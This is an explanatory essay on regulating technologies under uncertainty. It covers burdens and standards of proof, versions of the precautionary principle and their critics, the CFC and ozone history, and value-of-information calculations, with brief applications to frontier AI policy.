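# "More Study First": Caution, Evidence Demands and Delay in Technology Regulation

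## Two demands for more study, and the terms needed to compare them

Governments often have to decide what to do about a technology before anyone knows much about its effects on health, safety or the environment. Both supporters and opponents of regulation tend to ask for more research. People who oppose a rule want the research done before the government restricts the technology, and people who oppose the technology want the research done before it is sold or used. Lawyers, economists and scientists have argued about these requests since at least the 1970s, mostly over chemicals, medicines and pollution, and the same argument now comes up in debates about how to govern artificial intelligence (AI).

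In a hypothetical case, a company makes a chemical coating for the inside of food tins. One experiment has found liver damage in rats at high doses, but nobody has yet tracked the health of people who eat from the tins. The company asks the regulator not to restrict the coating until somebody shows that it harms people, while a campaigner asks the regulator to keep it off the market until somebody shows that it is safe. Both could sincerely say "we need more evidence before we act", but by "act" the company means restricting the coating and the campaigner means selling it.

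The company claims that the government should not regulate a technology until there is more evidence that it does harm. This is a *study-before-rule demand*. The campaigner claims that nobody should develop or release a technology until there is more evidence that it is safe, which is a *study-before-use demand*.

American law has contained both arrangements at once, as Sachs (2011) points out in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, as it stood when he wrote, the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a chemical. A drug company must get a new medicine through Food and Drug Administration review before selling it. Campaigners have long wanted chemicals to face something closer to the drug rules. Rachel's *Shifting the Burden of Proof*, an issue of an environmental newsletter,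 complained that new chemicals count as innocent until proven guilty, and proposed that regulators presume them harmful until someone has thoroughly tested them for every known kind of harm.

### What happens while the study runs

Suppose the study of the tins takes four years. If the company gets its way, people eat from coated tins for those four years, and if the coating is harmful some of them fall ill. If the campaigner gets her way, the company sells nothing for four years, and if the coating is safe the canneries spend those years using something else, possibly something worse. The scientists, the budget and the findings could be the same in both cases. The cases differ in their *default*, the state of affairs that holds until someone decides otherwise.

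The default also affects how soon findings arrive. A company already selling a product has little reason to hurry a study that can only hurt it, whereas a company waiting for permission wants results quickly. Sachs relies heavily on this difference in arguing for a strong version of the precautionary principle (the family of principles holding that lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing protection against serious harm). He would place a default "hold" on seriously threatening products, partly so that firms investigate the risks before the harm occurs. He gives less attention to the opposite incentive, which is that a campaigner who has already secured a hold gains nothing from a quick study.

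Both demands contain the word "until", but neither has a natural end point. Rachel concedes that even thorough testing would not prove a chemical safe, because new kinds of harm keep coming to light. The company can likewise always ask for a larger or longer study. Unless somebody says in advance how much evidence is enough, the default continues. Sachs sees this danger on his own side. He rejects versions of the principle that would halt any risky activity until its proponent proves it safe, and he reserves the hold for threats that are serious and backed by some credible evidence.

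The regulator can also adopt an *interim measure*, a limited and reversible rule that applies while a study is under way, instead of choosing between free sale and an outright ban. For example, she might keep the coating out of baby food or require a label on the tin. Sachs counts such use restrictions and warnings among the possible defaults. An interim measure costs the company less than a ban and exposes the public less than free sale does, so it reduces the harm from waiting whatever the study finds.

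### Two ways of being wrong

A *false negative* is treating a dangerous technology as safe, here by leaving a harmful coating on sale. A *false positive* is treating a safe technology as dangerous, here by taking a harmless coating off sale. While the study runs, the company's preferred default risks a false negative but rules out a false positive, and the campaigner's does the reverse.

No regulator can avoid both false positives and false negatives altogether. Hrudey and Leiss (2003), in *Risk management and precaution*, illustrate this with the arithmetic of medical screening, which applies equally to tin coatings. If 50 of 1,000 coatings under review are harmful, a laboratory test that flags 90 per cent of the harmful ones and clears 90 per cent of the safe ones will catch 45 harmful coatings and miss 5. It will also flag 95 safe ones, so fewer than a third of the flagged coatings will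 be harmful. If the regulator requires a stronger signal before flagging a coating, the test might clear 98 per cent of the safe coatings but catch only 70 per cent of the harmful ones. False positives would then fall from 95 to 19, and false negatives would rise from 5 to 15. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. The sound argument for more study is that it can lead to a better test, which can reduce both.

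Some false negatives come from misreading a study. The European Environment Agency has warned that when a study fails to find a statistically significant hazard, readers may take it as evidence that there is no hazard. Suppose a liver disease normally strikes one person in 1,000, and the coating raises that rate by half. Researchers who follow 2,000 people who eat from the tins should expect three cases instead of two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. They would correctly report no significant effect, and the company might quote them as having found no effect.

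Dividing the errors into two kinds is a simplification. The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* observes that real cases usually concern how potent a substance is and what exposure limit to set, and much less often a plain choice between "dangerous" and "safe". Critics of precaution also use the term "false positive" more loosely. According to Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, these critics worry about heavy regulation of minor risks as well as regulation of risks that do not exist. For the coating, then, the error will often be a limit that is too loose or too tight.

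### Burden of proof and standard of proof

Two further terms come from the courtroom, and people often confuse them. The *burden of proof* determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be before the decision changes. Suppose that, after the study of the tins, the experts estimate a one in three chance that the coating harms people. The table compares what happens then with what happens if nobody does the study, assuming that a regulator cannot treat ignorance alone as a ground for doubt.

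| Who must show what | Study done, one-in-three chance of harm | No study |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator must show that harm is more likely than not | On sale | On sale |
| Regulator must show a reasonable doubt about safety | Off sale | On sale |
| Company must show that safety is more likely than not | On sale | Off sale |
| Company must show safety beyond reasonable doubt | Off sale | Off sale |

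Once a study exists, the outcome depends on the standard of proof, and it hardly matters who carries the burden of proof. The decision is the same whether a regulator needs to show only a reasonable doubt or a company must dispel every reasonable doubt. Without a study, the outcome depends only on who carries the burden. Sachs thought that studies were usually missing in 2011, when the United States lacked basic toxicity data for the vast majority of chemicals in cookware, toys and food packaging.

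The economist Talbot Page argued in 1978, as the National Academies chapter reports, that the standard of proof should depend on how bad each error would be. If a substance could do far more harm than good, "at least a reasonable doubt" about its safety may be enough to restrict it, and a regulator need not wait until harm is "more likely than not". Food colourings were one of the easy cases, since people can do without them, while a tin lining that prevents food poisoning would be a harder one. Sachs mentions other tests that a legislature might write into law, such as requiring the company to prove "no substantial risk" or to prove that the benefits are greater than the risks.

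Choosing among these is partly moral. *Science and the Precautionary Principle in International Courts and Tribunals*, a legal study, argues that rules on the burden and standard of proof express values, such as fairness between the parties and the protection of health, as well as serving a procedural role. Two people can therefore agree about every fact in the rat experiment and still disagree about whether the company should be allowed to sell its coating.

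### Four things a call for study may be

"We need more evidence" can be a plain request for information. The regulator's toxicologist may not know how much of the coating gets into the food. She could find out with a six-month test, and if almost none does, she will drop the proposed restriction.

The company's lawyer, who has read the rat study closely and doesn't lack information, may use the same words to make a claim about the standard of proof. She thinks liver damage in rats, at doses no human will ever eat, is too weak a ground for a rule. The campaigner makes the same kind of claim from the other side when she calls a single reassuring study insufficient. More data might end this disagreement, but it is about how much the two errors matter, so it could continue however many experiments are done.

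People may also call for more study to gain time. A company earns money each month its product stays on sale, whatever the study finds. The motive isn't necessarily bad. Canneries may need a year to refit their machines for another lining, and a study gives them that year without anyone having to ask for it. A campaigner may hope that a small manufacturer runs out of money while its product is held off the market for study.

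The minister who has to sign the order may force a cannery to close if she restricts the coating, and may face the parents of sick children if she doesn't. A panel of toxicologists lets her share responsibility for the choice. That can be evasion, but it can also give the decision an authority she could not give it alone, particularly when the public trusts scientists more than ministers.

One letter can do all of this at once, and its author may not be sure of her own motives. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) includes three unattributed passages urging restraint until the evidence improves, for readers to guess the source of each. One comes from a cancer doctor's testimony to the US Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against climate action, and the third from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing a Californian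 AI bill. The passages are hard to tell apart. Casper and colleagues offer this as a reason for suspicion, since they think industries have often used calls for evidence to delay regulation. But if honest and dishonest speakers use the same sentences, sounding like a tobacco witness is not evidence of bad faith. Casper and colleagues themselves caution against treating everyone who asks for evidence-based AI policy as one group.

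*Stalling* means asking for study in a way that prevents a decision whatever the study finds, even if no one intends this. A sincere toxicologist can therefore stall. To tell whether she is stalling, we need facts beyond the wording of her request, such as whether any result would change her mind.

### Frontier AI and ageing evidence

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from writing prose to programming. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term in much this way in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and they call the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting while exposed to harm the "evidence dilemma". When the four-year study ends, the tin coating will still be the same substance, but "frontier AI" will refer to different models.

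*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) reports that developers replace a model family every six to nine months, while a randomised trial takes one to two years. The newest model named in a medical study was on average about four months old at publication in early 2023, and about eighteen months old by mid-2026. Slow research is only part of the explanation, since 62 per cent of the randomised trials had tested a family that its developer had already discontinued.

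Tests can go out of date just as quickly as studies. The UK AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that in December 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards and nobody was defending the network, so the result doesn't show that every real company is open to such an attack. Britain's cyber security agency nonetheless advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

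This makes both demands harder to meet. A regulator who must first show harm will often be showing it for a model people no longer use, and a developer who must first show safety has to do so again with each release. But *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) suggests that some evidence lasts longer than other evidence. Findings about what a model can do may need revising after a single new release, while findings about how much people trust these systems, or how institutions adopt them, may hold for much longer.

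## The precautionary principle and the objections to it

The precautionary principle entered law through environmental policy. West Germany based its environmental policy of the mid-1970s on a forerunner, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, and by 2003 at least fourteen international documents contained some version of the principle, according to *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003). Cass Sunstein, an American law professor, is the principle's best-known critic. Its supporters point to past warnings that were ignored. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, where proof of a link with lung disease came too late to prevent much of the damage.

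### Rio and Wingspread

Governments adopted the most quoted version of the principle at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." a cost-effective measure against environmental degradation. The declaration is not legally binding, but the UN climate convention of the same year, a treaty, has similar wording, and the European Community's treaty made the principle a basis of its environmental policy. When Sunstein wrote, lawyers still disagreed about whether the principle had also become customary international law, which binds states without a treaty.

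The other standard text is the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement*, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists agreed in 1998 at a private meeting at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. It has no legal force, but it is stricter than Rio. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not. Under it, people should take precautions "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and the burden of proof falls on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". The signatories also wanted an open and democratic process that examines every alternative, including doing nothing.

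### Three versions with a common structure

These texts contain three different claims, which people on both sides tend to run together.

The *no-excuse version*, which is Rio's, holds that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. A minister who follows it can't reject a restriction on the tin coating merely because the rat study leaves room for doubt, though she can still reject it as too expensive. Turner and Hartzell (2004) observe in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that a person who takes no precautions complies with Rio so long as he doesn't give scientific uncertainty as his reason.

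Under the *duty-to-act version*, a threat can justify or even require action while the science is still uncertain. Wingspread's sentence about taking precautions is an example.

The *proof-of-safety version* turns the study-before-use demand into a general rule and puts the burden of proof on the proponent of any activity. Calls to pause genetic engineering or AI often take this form. The Wingspread conveners came close to it in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle*, where they wrote that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness". The Sierra Club's *We support the precautionary principle* (2001) places the burden of proving harmlessness on the proponent and repeats Rio's sentence without the word "cost-effective".

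The philosopher Neil Manson showed in 2002 that all such formulations share a three-part structure, which Turner and Hartzell summarise. A *harm condition* describes the damage the activity might do. A *knowledge condition* sets how much anyone must know about the link between the activity and the damage. If both conditions hold, a *remedy* follows. The table sorts the texts by these parts and adds a "prohibitory" formulation that Sunstein takes from the legal scholar Richard Stewart.

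| Text | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, Principle 15 | Serious or irreversible damage | Short of full certainty | Don't use the doubt to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Any harm to health or environment | Some causal links unproven | Take precautions; proponent bears burden of proof |
| Stewart's prohibitory version | Substantial harm | Uncertain potential | Ban, unless proponent shows no appreciable risk |

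A lawmaker can vary each column separately. Stewart also describes milder remedies for uncertain threats, such as a safety margin below the lowest level known to do harm, or a duty to use the best available technology. Sunstein adds a duty to disclose the risk. People who reject a ban as "the precautionary principle" may therefore still accept a rule that requires a warning label.

### The argument, premise by premise

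Laid out in full, the case for acting on a particular threat runs as follows.

1. The activity may cause serious or irreversible harm.
2. Credible evidence supports this possibility but does not prove it.
3. If the government waits for proof, much of the harm will happen, or become impossible to undo, in the meantime.
4. Some available measure would reduce the danger without creating another as bad.
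5. A government ought to protect people from a serious and credible danger when it can do so without creating another as bad.

It follows that the government should take the measure now. The duty-to-act version needs all five premises. The no-excuse version makes the much weaker claim that the gap between "credible" and "proved" in premise 2 does not by itself defeat the argument. Supporters of the proof-of-safety version drop most of premise 2, because they think a lack of evidence of safety is enough. They also seldom check premise 4.

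Philosophers have had the most trouble with premise 2. Manson argued that if a bare possibility of catastrophe were enough, the principle would fail in the same way as Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. For all anyone knows, some god punishes people who believe out of prudence, and the precaution itself could likewise lead to catastrophe. Most defenders therefore ask for more than a bare possibility. Hopster finds that scholars of the principle agree that the threat must be a realistic possibility and not a "far-fetched fantasy". Turner and Hartzell reply that a threshold creates another problem, because a regulator who asks for too much evidence ends up with a principle that applies only when the uncertainty has gone. That is a reason to set the threshold carefully rather than abandon it, and a lawmaker can make it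 fairly definite, for instance by requiring a mechanism that laboratories have confirmed.

People who make a good request for more study are usually disputing premise 3. Waiting six months for the toxicologist's test does little harm if the suspected disease takes decades of exposure to develop, but the same request is much harder to defend if the damage builds up unseen and lasts for a century.

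Premise 5 is a modest moral claim, because it already assumes that the remedy is less dangerous than the threat. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Stephen John's stronger view that a government's duty not to harm its population overrides its weaker duty to do good, so that deaths from a bad regulatory decision count for more than benefits forgone. Anyone who rejects John's view can still accept premise 5. But his view matters a good deal when the benefit forgone is a life saved, and Sunstein's objection depends on such cases.

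### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein (2005) argues in *Laws of Fear* that the strongest forms of the precautionary principle are "literally incoherent" because there are risks on all sides. He takes a strong version to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. But regulation creates possible risks too, so anyone following the principle would have to both regulate and refrain from regulating.

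His examples show several ways this happens. Long testing protects patients from bad medicines, but it also keeps good ones from people who need them. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal, and some substitutes for asbestos are known to cause cancer. The cost of a rule can also change how people behave. In 2001 the US government was considering whether to cut the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion, at a cost of more than $200 million a year. Sunstein had estimated that the lower limit would save between five and about 112 lives a year. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would force small water companies to close, and that their customers would then dig wells with even more arsenic in them.

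Sunstein argues that many people think the principle gives clear guidance because they look at only some of the risks. People notice dangers that come easily to mind and neglect how unlikely they are. They also mind losses more than missed gains, trust nature too much, and overlook the side effects of rules. He notes that Europe has been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef, while the United States has been more cautious about mad cow disease. This pattern fits his account, but differences in farming, trade and recent experience could also produce it.

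The economist Alan Randall calls Sunstein's strong version a straw man, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses his reply. He argues that most formulations apply only to severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. The second point is right and important. The first is less fair to Sunstein, who quotes the president of Friends of the Earth telling a Senate subcommittee in 2002 that society should stop activities that risk significant damage until science shows that the damage will not occur. The Wingspread statement has no severity threshold either.

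A supporter of the proof-of-safety version could avoid the contradiction by applying the burden of proof only to new products, not to the rules that restrict them. The rule would then be consistent, but it would also protect existing practices, including harmful ones such as eating from unlined tins that cause food poisoning. The limited hold that Sachs proposes is a better solution, though it makes his Strong Precautionary Principle less general than its name suggests.

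Sunstein does not object to the no-excuse version. He calls it a truism, but a useful one, because interest groups demand certainty and some of the public agrees. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans said nobody should take costly steps against global warming until "we are sure" it is a problem.

### Gardiner and the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answered the charge of incoherence by narrowing the principle. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), he based it on *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is far too cautious as a general rule. Suppose one option is worth 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, and another is worth 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first, because 6 is more than 5, even if the 15 is almost certain.

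Gardiner, borrowing from the political philosopher John Rawls, therefore allows maximin only under four conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

- nobody can estimate the likelihoods of the outcomes with any confidence;
- the people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
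- the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

When a measure and its absence both threaten disaster, maximin cannot guarantee an acceptable minimum, so the conditions for applying Gardiner's principle are not met. A regulator choosing between reactors and coal therefore cannot use the principle to decide, but it does not lead her to contradictory conclusions. She will need another method, such as weighing expected costs and benefits.

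An example from Sven Ove Hansson, another philosopher, shows how much the conditions matter. A lake seems to be dying, and nobody is sure why. Adding iron acetate may save it, but would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Scientists hold three opinions. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the outcomes are these:

| | Only iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
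|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

The worst outcome of adding iron is −17 and the worst outcome of doing nothing is −12, so maximin favours doing nothing. Hansson accepts this as the cautious choice. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer *minimax regret*, which compares each result with the best one achievable in the same circumstances. Adding iron can leave the decision-maker at most 5 points worse off than the best choice, whereas doing nothing can leave her 7 points worse off, so under this rule she should add the iron. Two respectable rules for being cautious therefore lead to opposite choices. Gardiner's conditions would probably exclude the case, since the lake may die whatever anyone does and even the guaranteed minimum is bad.

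This approach applies only to a narrow range of cases. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, disputes that his principle captures our intuitions even in the standard environmental cases, and argues that no single formula can. Still, Sunstein himself ends up close to Gardiner. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, a later chapter of *Laws of Fear*, he proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", under which regulators may well do best to follow maximin when they face potential catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can assign.

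### Steel's test for the remedy

Daniel Steel, also a philosopher, keeps a wider principle and uses *proportionality* as the safeguard. He starts from the no-excuse version, which says that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats, and he treats it as a rule about how to choose rules. A regulator then fills in Manson's three slots for the case in hand, subject to the two parts of proportionality. *Consistency* means that the version which recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means that the regulator should choose the cheapest precaution that passes this test. The review of Steel's 2014 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that he relies on proportionality to block the charge of incoherence.

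Nuclear power illustrates the consistency test. Suppose a regulator applies the version "if an activity has a scientifically credible chance of causing a catastrophe, stop it". A reactor accident meets the condition, so she should close the reactors. But if coal plants will replace them, and coal has a credible chance of causing catastrophic warming, the same version also rules out the closure, which therefore fails the test. To pass it, she could require stronger evidence of catastrophe, which might exclude one of the two dangers, or choose another precaution, such as stricter reactor safety or a replacement other than coal. Sunstein had argued for abandoning the principle because of such conflicts, but Steel treats them as a reason to look for a different remedy.

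Steel's procedure also limits how much study a regulator can require. She first chooses a safety target and then adopts the least demanding knowledge condition that still gives consistent results. She may not set the condition so high that uncertainty leads to continual delay. The procedure's weakness is that it doesn't supply the target. A regulator who starts from "no liver disease from tins" may reach a different rule from one who starts from "no food poisoning", even if both follow Steel's steps correctly.

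### Which versions survive

None of the objections here defeats the no-excuse version, mainly because it is such a weak claim. It is also easier to evade than it looks, because the Rio Declaration rules out delay for lack of *full* certainty, and hardly anyone who asks for one more study admits to wanting full certainty. The tin company could keep extending its study without ever openly breaking Principle 15.

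The duty-to-act version survives in a restricted form. The harm must be serious, the evidence must be credible, and the remedy must pass the same test as the activity. Gardiner's version, Steel's version and Sunstein's principle for catastrophes all fit this description.

The proof-of-safety version of the precautionary principle fails as a rule for all activities. It can still be reasonable for a particular class of products, such as new medicines, if the legislature has considered what people lose by waiting and has said how much proof is enough.

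### The ozone layer

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet-B radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would destroy some of this ozone. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they don't burn, poison people or react with much. The two chemists argued that because CFCs react with so little, they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off a chlorine atom. The chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule by taking one of its oxygen atoms, then loses that oxygen to a free oxygen atom. It can repeat this many thousands of times.

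Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone. The evidence was laboratory chemistry and measurements showing that CFCs were accumulating in the air. DuPont, the largest producer, told Congress in late 1974 that the link between CFCs and ozone loss was an unproven hypothesis and that regulation should wait for more research. The company promised to stop production if credible data showed a threat to health, but it didn't specify what data would count.

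The request had some merit, since several reaction rates were poorly known. In September 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued releases would eventually destroy about 7 per cent of the ozone, with a plausible range from 2 to 20 per cent. It too advised waiting for more research before regulating, but for no more than two years. In March 1978 federal agencies issued a ban on CFCs in all but essential aerosols, to take effect in stages from that autumn. The ban did not cover refrigerators, air conditioners or foam.

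The 1978 decision fits the restricted duty-to-act version well. Premise 3 was unusually strong because CFCs stay in the air for decades or longer and could not be removed. The case also met Gardiner's conditions. Estimates of the damage were shaky, the mechanism was realistic, the possible outcome was more skin cancer across the world for generations, and people gave up very little by switching to pump sprays and roll-on deodorants. The remedy also passes Steel's consistency test, because although some replacement propellants are flammable, spray-can fires would not cause harm on a global scale. An immediate ban on CFCs in refrigerators would have been much harder to justify, as it could have spoiled food or brought back the toxic gases that CFCs had replaced.

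The Academy's estimate of eventual ozone loss then fluctuated. It rose to about 16 per cent in 1979, then fell to between 5 and 9 per cent in 1982 and between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. An opponent of the aerosol ban could have cited the 1984 figure as vindication. Meanwhile other uses of CFCs grew, and world production climbed back towards its 1974 level.

In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay had been falling every spring, with October levels down about 40 per cent since the 1970s. None of the models had predicted this, because none included the chlorine reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds in the polar stratosphere. Ten years of research had improved the models without revealing this omission, and the discovery came from routine measurements that the British had been taking since the 1950s.

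Scientists disagreed about the cause of the ozone hole. Some blamed chlorine from CFCs, others a change in air circulation, and others nitrogen compounds linked to the solar cycle. Diplomats did not wait for them to agree. They relied on the older prediction that CFCs would gradually thin the ozone layer worldwide, which had much wider support by then. DuPont had begun supporting international limits in 1986. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. Research aircraft were still flying into the hole from southern Chile that month. Their measurements, which showed ozone dropping sharply where chlorine monoxide rose, became public about two weeks after the signing.

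Ozone is a favourable case for precaution, and people cite it partly because the threat turned out to be real. If the two chemists had been wrong, Americans would have changed their deodorants unnecessarily, and few would remember the false positive. The 1987 treaty would have been a more expensive mistake, but the signatories limited the potential loss by agreeing to a 50 per cent cut instead of a complete ban, and to reassess the controls against new evidence in 1990 and at least every four years after that. In March 1988, after an international panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. At the 1990 review the parties agreed to phase them out completely.

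## When waiting for information is worth its cost

When the US National Academy of Sciences advised in 1976 that regulation of CFCs could wait up to two years, it was accepting further emissions in exchange for better figures. Decision theorists assess such trade-offs by estimating the *value of information*, which is how much better a regulator can expect her decision to turn out if she has a study's results first. A study has value in this sense only if at least one possible result would change what she does. Waiting for it is justified only if that value exceeds the cost of the study plus the harm done while it runs.

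### A worked example

Suppose a technology has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, in which case it will cause a loss of $100 million. A permanent rule costs $8 million and prevents the whole loss. Without a rule, the expected loss is 0.1 × $100 million = $10 million. A regulator who has to choose today and wants the lowest expected cost will therefore adopt the rule.

She could instead commission a study that takes a year, costs 1 and always gives the right answer. She would then need the rule only in the one case in ten where the technology is dangerous, at an expected cost of 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. If the answer were free and instant, it would cut her expected cost from 8 to 0.8, so the information is worth 7.2. After she pays for the study, 6.2 is left.

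The remaining cost is the harm done during the year. If *d* is the fraction of the loss that falls in that year, the expected harm is 0.1 × 100 × *d*, or 10*d*, and the total cost of waiting is 1 + 0.8 + 10*d* = 1.8 + 10*d*. This is less than 8 as long as *d* is below 0.62. Waiting can make sense even if half the damage would come in the first year, because nine times out of ten the rule would have been a waste of money.

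Few real studies are that good. Suppose the study detects only half of dangerous technologies and raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of safe ones. If the regulator follows the result, four things can happen.

| Outcome | Chance | Cost if it happens | Chance × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, detected | 0.05 | 100d, then 8 for the rule | 5d + 0.4 |
| Dangerous, missed | 0.05 | 100 | 5 |
| Safe, false alarm | 0.09 | 8 | 0.72 |
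| Safe, cleared | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

Adding 1 for the study brings the total to 7.12 + 5d, so waiting beats an immediate rule only if d is below about 0.18. Most of the total comes from the dangers that the study misses.

A study that overruns may no longer be worth the wait. With the same figures, if the harm is spread evenly over twenty years, each year of waiting adds 0.05 to d. The weak study would then be worth waiting three years for, but not four, even if the extra time added nothing to research costs.

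Some studies aren't worth any wait. Suppose the rule costs 4 instead of 8. A reassuring result from the weak study lowers the chance of danger from 10 per cent to 5.8 per cent (0.05 out of 0.86), but the expected loss is then 5.8, still more than the cost of the rule. The regulator would adopt the rule whatever the result, so the study is worthless to her even if it is free and instant.

### Quick tests and precise tests

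Regulators have seldom included the harm from delay in such calculations. According to a presentation from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2023), earlier value-of-information work on chemicals had not explicitly considered how timely the data were. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) added timeliness and compared two tests for a hypothetical chemical to which 350 million people are exposed. Before testing, the chemical's toxicity is uncertain by a factor of ten million. A one-year test costing $5,000 narrows the uncertainty to a factor of 10,000, while a five-year test costing $5 million narrows it to a factor of 100.

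They first considered a regulator who acts only when she is confident that the risk exceeds a fixed target. If both results arrived at once, the slow test would be worth more to her, $36.7 billion against $31.4 billion for the quick one. Once the delay is counted, the quick test is worth more, $28.9 billion against $23.1 billion. The slow test still helps her, but only because she would do nothing without it. They then considered a regulator who weighs costs against benefits and can act on what she already knows. She would have cut exposure by 73 per cent straight away, and for her the five-year wait made society $2.3 billion worse off than having no test at all.

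When the chemical's toxicity was less uncertain to begin with, the confidence-seeking regulator gained more from the slow test, because it was much more likely to settle the matter. All these figures depend on assumed inputs. *EPA Value of Information Report* (Devito, Harrill and colleagues, 2024) used the same method to assess a faster kind of chemical review that the EPA had developed itself, and found large benefits from the extra speed. Regardless of the agency's figures, a rough answer can be worth more than a good one that arrives several years later.

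### Protection while the study runs

So far, the regulator in the worked example has had only two options, a permanent rule or no protection. Suppose she can also adopt an interim measure that costs 1 for the year and prevents that year's harm. With the perfect study, she pays 1 for the study, 1 for the measure and an expected 0.8 for the rule, a total of 2.8 whatever the value of d. Waiting without protection costs 1.8 + 10d, so the interim measure is better whenever d is above 0.1, because the harm it avoids, 10d, is then greater than its cost of 1.

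With the weak study, a detected danger now costs only the 8 for the rule, and a missed one costs 100 × (1 − d), because the measure prevents the first year's harm. The total is 1 + 1 + 0.4 + 5(1 − d) + 0.72 = 8.12 − 5d. It falls as d rises because less of the harm from a missed danger comes after the measure ends.

| Option | d = 0.05 | d = 0.15 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule now | 8 | 8 | 8 |
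| Perfect study, no protection | 2.3 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Perfect study, interim measure | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Weak study, no protection | 7.37 | 7.87 | 9.62 |
| Weak study, interim measure | 7.87 | 7.37 | 5.62 |

On these figures, an immediate permanent rule is never the cheapest choice. Even with the weak study, waiting without protection is cheaper when d is small, and waiting with protection is cheaper when d is larger.

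That conclusion depends on what the interim measure does. If it stops only half of the year's harm, d has to exceed 0.2 for the measure to be worthwhile. If it postpones the harm, so that a missed danger still causes the full loss of 100 later, the weak study with protection has an expected loss of 8.12, slightly worse than the immediate rule. The measure must also be temporary, because if nobody lifts it, the regulator has adopted a permanent rule without deciding to.

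A complete halt can also prevent regulators from getting evidence, because people learn about some dangers only by using a technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm, such as an AI company, that learns both by scaling up its technology and by letting time pass. The firm cannot scale back down. It bears less of the harm than society does, or captures more of the gain, and it may know things that the regulator doesn't. The paper proves that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an *adaptive speed limit*, which means capping how far the firm may scale up in each period and revising the cap as evidence arrives.

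In rough outline, Koh and Sanguanmoo argue that the regulator should set the cap at the level she would choose herself, given what she knows. If the firm goes more slowly than the cap allows, it must fear bad news, and since bad news would hurt society at least as much as the firm, society gains from the firm's caution too. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know what the firm knows, but she must be able to measure how far the technology has scaled and to enforce the cap. They leave open how she would do either.

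### Two kinds of irreversibility

In the 1970s, economists worked out the value of keeping a choice open in debates about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much later generations will value it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that a planner who replaces each uncertain value with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if she is not averse to risk.

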